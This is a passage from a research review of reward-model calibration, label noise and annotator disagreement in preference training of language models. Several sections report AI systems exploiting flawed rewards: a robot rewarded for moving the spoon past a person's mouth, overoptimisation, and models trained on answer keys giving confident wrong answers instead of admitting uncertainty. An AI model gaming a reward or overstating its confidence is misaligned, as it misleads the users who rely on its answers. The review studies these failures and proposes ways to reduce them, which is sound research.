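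Aouad and colleagues prove that noise does not change how the achievable gain grows with the data, though it can make the gain smaller. In their proof, every response in a set is compared with every other, so random errors average out. In the experiments, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the reward model could average out errors only by learning what responses have in common.

They trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on both noisy and noise-free labels, for one pass each. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold reward from up to 8,192 samples grew roughly in line with √(ln M) for both sizes. The fit was looser with noisy labels. For the smaller model, the curve explained 95% of the variation in gold reward instead of 99%, and a curve based on ln M fitted equally well. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only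 on noise-free labels.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, varied how sensitive simulated annotators were to differences in response quality, which produced error rates of 5% to 38%. They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers that judge each response separately and predict whether it will win its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but their reward in best-of-500 sampling fell more than the classifiers' did as errors became more common. Sun and colleagues consider only the ranking of responses important for this purpose, so their comparison does not show which kind of model is better calibrated.

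### High test accuracy and failing policies

A reward model can be accurate on test pairs and still produce a poor policy, because the policy may behave in ways those pairs don't cover. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot tasks such as reaching for a target or feeding a person with a spoon. They generated preference labels from a known true reward, trained small networks on those labels and then trained robots to maximise the learned reward.

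The problem appeared even with perfect labels. In the feeding task, the learned reward identified the better of two attempts 97.6% of the time on test data, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In most training examples, the spoon approached the person from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction, even when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head.

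Tien and colleagues then added several kinds of noise, including random flips of 10% of the labels. Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. A simulated annotator who chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, but this still reduced performance considerably.

To find out why, they measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, where zero means that the two rank behaviour the same way. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 compared with 0.165). It was farther away on the situations that robots encountered during reinforcement learning (0.164 compared with 0.130).

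Larger reward networks showed the same pattern in a separate test. A network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward on the training data than one with layers of 128 and 64 units (a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233), but farther from it during reinforcement learning (0.707 compared with 0.598). Extra capacity helped only some of the robots. Tien and colleagues did not combine different network sizes with different amounts of noise, so they cannot say whether noise harms larger networks more. Their networks also learned from lists of joint angles and distances without pretraining, so the results may not apply to language models.

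### What the experiments leave open

The theory predicts that confidence depends on how wrong labels, model size and training length combine. The main experiments on language models cover only parts of this combination:

| Experiment | Wrong labels added | Parameters in the reward model | Training passes | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Flip rates from 0% towards 50% | 350 million to 7 billion | Not stated | Accuracy, ECE |
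| Wu | 0% to 50% | 86 million and 2 billion | 1 | Accuracy, margins, gold reward |
| Gao and colleagues | None | 3 million to 3 billion | 1, with one test of 4 | Gold reward |
| Coste and colleagues | 0%, 25% and 35% | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 5 | Gold reward |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0% and 33.6% | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 1 | Gold reward |

None of these experiments varies the number of passes over noisy labels. Gao and colleagues found that four passes gave the same gold reward as one, while four times as much data gave a much higher reward, but their labels contained no random errors to memorise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with random ones and trained reward models for five passes. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. This is milder noise than a 50% flip rate, because a random label is sometimes right. Accuracy can thus remain fairly high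 after five passes over many wrong labels, but the result gives no information about confidence. The experiments show that confidence falls in at least some reward models trained in ordinary ways, and they therefore do not contradict the prediction that models become overconfident once they memorise wrong labels.

Flip rates in experiments are also hard to match to real annotators' error rates. Coste and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25% because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more. But two annotators who each make independent errors on 25% of pairs would disagree on 37.5% of them. Under the same assumption, a disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each. Wu asked 50 people to relabel pairs from HH-RLHF, and they agreed with the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time. If errors caused all of this disagreement and were equally common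 in the original and new labels, about a third of the labels would be wrong. But the disagreement could also reflect different preferences, in which case none of the labels would have to be wrong.

Random flips are therefore a poor substitute for annotator disagreement. Both can produce a 70–30 split. As with the ten votes on the condolence notes, a prediction of 70% is right only if the minority votes reflect real preferences. Random flips also affect clear and disputed pairs at the same rate, whereas *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real preference noise is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

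Overoptimisation does not measure calibration either. Halving all of a reward model's margins would change its ECE but not which responses best-of-12,500 sampling selects. A perfectly calibrated model can also lead to overoptimisation, because calibration is averaged over the pairs in a test set, while strong optimisation favours unusual responses that the model scores too highly.

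## What reward models predict where annotators disagree

Some datasets keep every annotator's vote, which lets researchers study real disagreement instead of simulating it with flipped labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 across 12,000 pairs, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference. Earlier releases of both datasets contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's also left out the pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored.

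### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as split if annotators chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The two split rates are hard to compare because HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately, and they may have given two responses the same score even if they would have picked a winner in a direct comparison.

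A high rate of splits can come from annotators' mistakes rather than different tastes. If everyone prefers the same response but each annotator independently makes a mistake on 10% of pairs, a panel of four will split on 34% of pairs.

### Why they disagree

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to the same pair.

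| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
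| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of the annotators' disagreements. Kappa, which here counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively.

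Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their classification only partly supports this, because its categories describe the responses and not the annotators. The "errors" in the last row are faults in a response, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. No category covers careless annotation, so if an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length.

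The votes on length may also not reflect stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context, and that they interpret the same question differently. Asking the same annotators again would show how many of their choices stay the same, but neither dataset includes repeat votes.

### Reward models on agreed and split pairs

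Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models make weaker predictions on pairs that annotators disagree about. They trained models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, either on one aggregated label per item or on every annotator's label as a separate record. Some were Bradley–Terry models. Others, trained only on HelpSteer2, used regression to predict each response's score from 1 to 5.

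They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

The test used 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The researchers compared unanimous pairs (meaning no annotator rejected the majority's choice), pairs that most annotators called a tie, and split pairs. They call a split substantial if some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Substantial splits occurred in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

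The next table gives the average probability that each Bradley–Terry model assigned to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%. For the regression models and Nemotron, it gives the average difference between the two scores. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a substantially split pair a smaller margin than a pair on which annotators agreed, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

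| Reward model and test data | Unanimous pairs | Agreed ties | AUROC for finding split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron 70B, MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels, MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels, MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 0.438 |
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 0.482 |
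| Bradley–Terry, all labels, HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated labels, HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

Every model made weaker predictions on agreed ties than on unanimous pairs, but none could pick out the split pairs. For example, the regression model trained on aggregated labels gave split pairs an average score difference of 1.22, closer to the 1.57 for unanimous pairs than to the 0.86 for ties. The difference rose to 1.34 on substantially split pairs, even though annotators disagreed most on these.

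Zhang and colleagues describe the AUROC values as slightly worse than random. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs (about 55) were substantially split, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these values are indistinguishable from chance. Nemotron's 0.400 is low enough to suggest that it did give split pairs larger margins.

Four votes are also too few to sort pairs reliably. Suppose half of all pairs divide the population 70 to 30 and the other half 90 to 10. A panel of four will be unanimous on about a quarter of the first kind and split on about a third of the second. Even a model that predicted the true share exactly for every pair would have an AUROC of only 0.71 for distinguishing split from unanimous panels, and the tested models score well below that.

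### What training on all labels changed

On MultiPref, training on all labels lowered the average prediction for unanimous pairs from 79% to 67%, which roughly halves the corresponding margin, from 1.32 to 0.71. The prediction for agreed ties fell from 66% to 58%. On HelpSteer2, the Bradley–Terry predictions fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points, while the regression model's score differences shrank by more than half.

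The shift is in the direction that the theory of majority votes predicts, but its size differs. With four annotators and ties broken at random, the binomial formula would turn a 67% preference into 75%, less than the 79% observed. For HelpSteer2's 72%, the formula gives at least 81%, more than the 75% from the model trained on aggregated labels.

Comparing these predictions with the models' accuracy against individual annotators' labels gives a rough check on overconfidence. It is rough because annotators could call a tie, which a two-way prediction can't match. Skywork's predictions averaged at least 76% even on agreed ties, but it matched only 65.1% of the labels, so it was overconfident by more than 10 points. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on aggregated MultiPref labels was probably overconfident too, since its predictions averaged 66% on ties and 79% on unanimous pairs, and its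 accuracy was 66.3%. The model trained on all labels had an accuracy of 64.8%, within the range of its average predictions (58% to 67%). On HelpSteer2, both Bradley–Terry models' accuracies were also within the range of their average predictions.

Training on all labels may therefore have made the MultiPref model's confidence about right on average without making the model better at identifying split pairs. Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low despite this failure, because overconfidence on evenly split pairs can cancel out underconfidence on unanimous ones.

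### Contested responses in *Artificial Hivemind*

Larger panels of annotators measure disagreement more precisely. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per item on responses to 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Annotators rated 15 responses to each request from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and compared 10 pairs of responses per request, giving 12,500 comparisons.

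The researchers compared average human judgements with scores from three kinds of model:

- 56 language models, scored by perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a response
- 6 reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench
- 4 language models prompted to act as judges, including GPT-4o

They calculated correlations on all the items, on subsets of responses with similar quality, and on subsets with the most disagreement. They selected responses of similar quality by removing those with unusually high or low ratings, or by keeping pairs that many annotators called similar. For ratings, the subsets with the most disagreement were the 2% to 16% of responses with the highest entropy, which measures how evenly the 25 ratings were spread over the five possible scores.

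Correlations fell substantially on both kinds of subset for all three kinds of model. For example, the correlation for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, was 0.38 on the full set and between −0.20 and 0.15 on eight narrower subsets. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are less well calibrated to human judgement where people disagree, and suggest training them mainly on examples with clearer differences and higher agreement.

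### Why the correlations would fall anyway

A correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how good the model is. Height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If a model's errors stay the same size while the standard deviation of human scores shrinks to a fraction u of its earlier value, a correlation of ρ becomes

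ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Halving the spread lowers the correlation from ρ = 0.38 to 0.20, and quartering the spread lowers it to 0.10. Removing responses with unusually high or low ratings narrows the spread by design.

Selecting responses for disagreement also narrows the range of average ratings, though less visibly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the entropy of ratings is highest, at 2.32 bits, when annotators use all five scores equally often, which makes the average exactly 3. A response with an average of 4 can have an entropy of at most 1.94 bits. The most contested responses therefore tend to have averages near 3, which leaves little variation for a model to predict.

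For comparisons, Jiang and colleagues define disagreement as

1 − (larger number of votes for one response + half the ties) / total votes

This equals the losing side's share of the votes, with each tie counted as half a vote for each side. An even split without ties scores the maximum of 0.5, and so does a pair that all 25 annotators call a tie. The measure therefore selects pairs with almost no average preference, whether people disagree about them or agree that they are equally good.

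Average ratings are also less reliable for items annotators disagree about. The standard error of an average of 25 ratings is a fifth of the standard deviation of the individual ratings. If annotators use all five scores equally often, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the standard error is 0.28. For a response with half that standard deviation, the standard error is 0.14.

The two effects together could account for most of the fall. Suppose the true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the full set and 0.25 on the contested subset, and the standard errors are 0.14 and 0.28. A model with a correlation of 0.38 on the full set would then have a correlation of about 0.14 on the subset, even if it judged contested responses as well as the others. The standard deviations are illustrative, but the result is close to the upper end of Qwen's range.

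Chance could explain some of the lower values. The full set has 750 rated responses, so the most contested 2% are only 15, and a correlation from 15 items has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Testing 56 language models on the same 15 responses does not remove this uncertainty, because an unusual set of responses would affect them all.

Models may still be worse at judging contested responses. Researchers could test this by splitting the 25 annotators into two groups and measuring how well one group's averages predict the other's on the same subset. If the correlation between the groups fell as much as the models' correlations did, the models would have no special difficulty with disagreement.

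Correlations do not measure the size of score differences, so even a real fall in correlation would not show overconfidence. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by ten leaves every correlation unchanged but shrinks a margin of 4.60 to 0.46, which lowers the prediction from 99% to 61%. A model that gave nearly equal scores to all contested responses could have a correlation of zero and still be well calibrated. Jiang and colleagues say that reward models give widely different scores to responses that people like equally. Skywork's 76% on agreed ties is more direct evidence for this claim than the correlations are.

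### Aggregation, model choice or training data

In Zhang and colleagues' test, models trained on aggregated labels and models trained on all labels both failed to identify split pairs, so aggregation cannot fully explain the failure. The comparison is better evidence that aggregation raises confidence, because both kinds of model used the same base model and the same pairs. But the models trained on all labels had three to five times as many training records. The models may also have trained for different lengths of time, because the researchers ran up to ten passes and kept the best-performing checkpoint, and longer training can raise confidence whatever the labels.

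A language model prompted to act as a judge made similar errors without any training on the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues asked it to compare the responses and allowed it to call a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of unanimous pairs, 42.6% of agreed ties and 73.8% of split pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 51.9% and 57.3%, so it named a winner somewhat less often for split pairs than for unanimous ones, though not for substantially split pairs (65.0%). When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. The judge's earlier training may have included aggregated preferences, so aggregation may still have contributed to these errors.

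The form of the reward model may be part of the problem. If 60% of people always prefer the longer of two condolence notes and 40% always prefer the shorter, then every pair drawn from four notes of different lengths divides people 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce that split for every pair, because its margin between two notes is the sum of the margins between the neighbouring notes from one to the other. Trained equally on all pairs, it predicts 55% for neighbouring notes, 60% for notes two steps apart and 65% for the shortest against the longest. Its confidence grows with the difference in length while the disagreement stays the same. This could help explain large margins on pairs that differ sharply in style, although an error of 5 points is too small to account for the results alone.

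Models trained from the same base on the same data, but to predict a spread of scores instead of a single score, identified the pairs that divide annotators with an AUROC of up to 0.65. The text of the responses therefore contains some information about which pairs divide people, which makes it less likely that the 8-billion-parameter base model was unable to detect such pairs.

Skywork, one of the larger public models, was more confident than the 8-billion-parameter models but slightly less accurate on MultiPref than the one trained on aggregated labels (65.1% compared with 66.3%). It differs from them in size, base model and training data (only the smaller models had trained on MultiPref), so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

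Jiang and colleagues suggest that models see too few contested examples. This is plausible for models trained on the original release of HelpSteer2, which excluded such examples, but Zhang and colleagues trained their own models on data that included contested pairs, and those models still failed to recognise them. However, 10,000 or 12,000 pairs may be too few to learn which of many styles and topics divide people, especially with only a handful of votes on each pair. Neither study varied the amount of training data, and Jiang and colleagues trained no reward models. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to train the same base model on datasets of several sizes, comparing aggregated with individual labels at the same number of records.

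## Confidence of language models before and after preference training

Users deal with the policy and never see the reward model's scores, so what matters to them is whether the policy itself is overconfident. Researchers measure a policy's confidence in three ways:

- **Token probability.** On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the letter it picks.
- **Stated confidence.** Someone asks the model how sure it is, and it replies with a figure or a phrase such as "very high".
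- **Spread across samples.** Someone asks the same question many times and groups the responses by meaning. If 35 of 50 responses name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 70%.

The target also changes. A reward model's predictions concern people's choices, but these three measures concern right answers.

Most of the early evidence came from the laboratories that trained the models. Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) both found that pretrained models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF made their calibration worse. Santurkar and co-authors (2023) asked language models opinion-poll questions and found that training on human feedback could narrow a model's answers to a single dominant opinion.

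### Measurements on the same models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training (all training that follows pretraining). They calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) from token probabilities.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Share of answers wrong after |
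|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The last column is also the ECE of a model that gives 100% to every answer it picks, so both Gemma models were close to complete certainty. (The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but values this high fit only one calculated on the chosen answer.)

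Within each family, the smaller model had the higher ECE after post-training. Most of that gap comes from accuracy, since the larger models were nearly as certain but gave fewer wrong answers. As a share of the maximum in the last column, the ECE was 54% for the smaller Llama model and 53% for the larger one, and the Qwen and Gemma pairs were similarly close.

The chat format accounts for little of the change. Post-training raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points when the researchers kept the plain prompt, and the chat format added another 2.7.

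The calibration of stated confidence also got worse. When the researchers asked the models for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE rose from 0.39 before post-training to 0.61 after it. A model that answered "100%" every time would score 0.75, because three of the four options are wrong. Depending on how the researchers asked, the post-trained models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it.

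Because post-training combines several stages, the comparison can't show which of them did the damage.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, came closer to separating the stages of training. They measured how much 50 sampled answers to each question varied, in more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

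One explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. If a model assigns its answers 70% probability but is right 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers lowers the loss, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. Reinforcement learning and DPO minimise other losses, which need not fall when calibration improves.

One study compared the calibration of three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, a version with supervised training on example answers, and Zephyr, which had also gone through DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and Zephyr was much worse. This is good evidence that the preference stage can cause overconfidence by itself, as the 1/β formula would suggest. It is weak evidence about human disagreement, though, because Zephyr learned from an AI model's rankings.

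Post-trained models were overconfident in some settings but underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school maths problems. There, their most common answer was correct more often than the share of samples giving it would suggest. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's RLHF-trained chat version more than those of the pretrained model. Sampling answers to only one phrasing can therefore make a chat model look more certain than it is.

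### Reward models and confident wording

Stated confidence is part of the response, so a reward model scores it too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects the reward. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each of a set of responses from RewardBench, with an instruction that explained the scale. In the most informative comparison, the two responses were identical except that one had a score of 7 to 10 and the other had a score of 0 to 3.

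The test covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained policy whose probabilities also imply a reward. Both consistently scored the more confident copy of a response higher, whether RewardBench listed that response as the better or worse of its pair. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the models probably generalised from something else in their training, such as a preference for assured wording.

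The researchers then tried two corrections. One fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other kept the original reward model but adjusted its rewards during PPO, so that high stated confidence paid off only when the response itself scored above the recent average. With Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, directly, the results were:

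| Training | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| Standard PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| PPO with corrected reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO with adjusted rewards | 0.046 | 77.0% |

Both corrections helped, which supports the idea that the reward affects stated confidence. But the model trained with standard PPO also had a lower ECE than the supervised model it started from. The same was true in 9 of the 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse.

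Rising accuracy explains much of this. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with step-by-step answers rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If confidence exceeded accuracy throughout, average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after. The supervised model had almost no room to become more confident. When Mistral-7B answered directly, the ECE rose on five of six datasets, but by less than 0.02 on each. The experiments show that the reward models were clearly biased, but that standard PPO affected the policies much less.

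Newer reward models have a related bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, most of them near the top of public rankings, on questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but all five favoured the direct version. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues did not train policies against these models, so they did not measure how much of the bias a policy would pick up.

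Human labels are a plausible source of this overconfidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data for phrases that strengthen a claim ("I'm certain") or weaken it ("I think"). Annotators marked down weakened claims and slightly preferred plain statements, which they chose 9% more often. They did not favour strengthened claims. A reward model's scores followed the same pattern, with plain statements scoring highest. RLHF-trained models used more strengtheners than weakeners, while pretrained and instruction-tuned models did the opposite.

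Random label noise only weakens existing preferences, so it can't explain a preference against hedged answers. A dislike of hedging that annotators share is a systematic bias, and majority voting and policy training would both strengthen it. Annotators may also have had good reason to rate some hedged answers lower, for instance when the answer was clearly correct and didn't need a hedge.

Preference labels can also favour hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed VLFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated responses about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The count did not control for correctness, and a hedge such as "appears to be" may simply be accurate when a picture is unclear. Still, training a policy on these labels could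 make it hedge more.

### Overconfidence from error-free rewards

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart. Answer X is right for 60% of them and answer Y for the other 40%, and an error-free answer key gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A model that always answers X is right on 60% of the questions, while one that answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time is right on only 52%. The reward therefore favours the model that gives X 100% of its probability, which is overconfident by 40 points even though the labels contain no mistakes or disagreement.

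Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. During training, the model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because accuracy improves, so Ma and colleagues counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The result comes from one model on one small test, with eight samples per problem.

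In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared supervised training, GRPO and DPO on the same data. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested it on seven tasks, including trivia, common sense and school maths. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

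| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

On average, ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. This supports a weaker claim than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that both methods degraded the model's confidence. The developers had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment could not show how reinforcement learning affects a well-calibrated model. It does show that supervised training removed most of the calibration error, while GRPO and DPO, given the same answers, left most of it.

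The labels can't explain that difference. For DPO, the preferred response was a correct answer and the rejected one was a random wrong answer or, for open questions, an empty response. Each pair had a single label, assigned without annotator votes, so no finite margin minimises the loss, as in the theory of DPO for this case.

The remaining errors included both underconfidence and overconfidence. The researchers sorted the GRPO-trained model's TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth group, average confidence was 1% and 44% of the answers were right. In the sixth, average confidence was 96% and 67% were right. The model's confidence had become nearly all-or-nothing, so it was too low for the fifth group and too high for the sixth.

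Changing the reward while keeping the answer key gives a more direct test. In Tan, Lin and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), the model gives an answer and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Under the correctness-only scheme, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Another scheme, based on the Brier score, pays

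1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one

Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the expected reward is highest when c equals the model's chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues trained three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on maths and reading questions. Correctness-only rewards generally produced the most overconfidence, except with Qwen3 4B on one maths dataset, where many responses had an invalid format. Brier-based rewards left Qwen 2.5 3B well calibrated on BigMath, another maths dataset. Accuracy barely differed. On BigMath's hard questions, it was 32.3% with correctness-only rewards and 31.2% with Brier-based rewards.

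The correctness-only scheme gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states, so the model has no direct incentive to state high confidence. Since language models often overstate their confidence before this training begins, the scheme may have preserved overconfidence more than it created it.

Scoring against an answer key can also discourage a model from answering "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give that answer zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes how, as a result, models trained on checkable answers refuse far fewer questions and some of the former refusals become confident errors.

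Policies can therefore become overconfident without noisy human labels, though such labels may still contribute. Measuring how much they contribute would require training some copies of one model on individual votes and others on majority votes for the same pairs, then comparing the resulting policies' confidence. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Predicting how annotators will split

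A language model can be well calibrated about facts and still predict poorly how much people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions in online posts and, in HelpSteer2, preferences between chatbot responses. The 60 setups combined five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of getting the prediction. One was to ask the model for a percentage, and the other was to ask it ten times for the most likely label and count the answers.

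On items where at least a third of annotators had dissented, asking the model for a percentage gave an estimate closer to the real split than repeated sampling did in 98% of comparisons. Repeated samples tended to miss the disagreement, although they predicted the majority's label better.

Ni and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF-trained models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose training centres on problems with checkable answers. On the disputed items, the reasoning models came closer than the RLHF-trained models to the real vote split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62% of comparisons but were no better at identifying which items divide people.

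Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since telling the RLHF-trained models to think step by step improved their predictions for disputed items in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference. In a sample of cases where the two kinds of model disagreed, the reasoning model's output usually relied on everyone applying the annotation guidelines the same way, while the RLHF-trained model's output took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their answers.

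The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because only the largest reasoning model, with 671 billion parameters, was trained with it directly as part of the R1 series. The four smaller ones were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating R1's written answers.

Neither kind of model did well on the disputed items. The minority's share was always between a third and a half, so a prediction of 50% for every item would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over the five model sizes, the language models' predictions were off by 19 to 29 points. A constant guess of 50% has an advantage here because the items were selected for disagreement, and it would do badly on items where people agree. Still, the size of the errors shows that the models often predicted far more agreement than there was.

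Larger models were better mainly at predicting the majority's label. Ni and colleagues correlated performance with the logarithm of model size in 30 combinations of dataset, prompt and reasoning. The correlation was positive in 87% of them for predicting the majority's label, 73% for identifying which items divide people, and 57% for predicting the split on disputed items.

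## Trials of training on the full spread of human judgements

Taking a majority vote discards annotators' disagreement before training starts, so the most direct remedy is to keep that disagreement in the labels. If seven of ten annotators prefer the shorter condolence note, the best Bradley–Terry margin stays at 0.85 with a soft label of 0.7, however long training lasts.

### Soft labels and their limit

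In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same four datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain human votes, while the votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. Soft labels produced smaller margins than majority labels, as the theory predicts.

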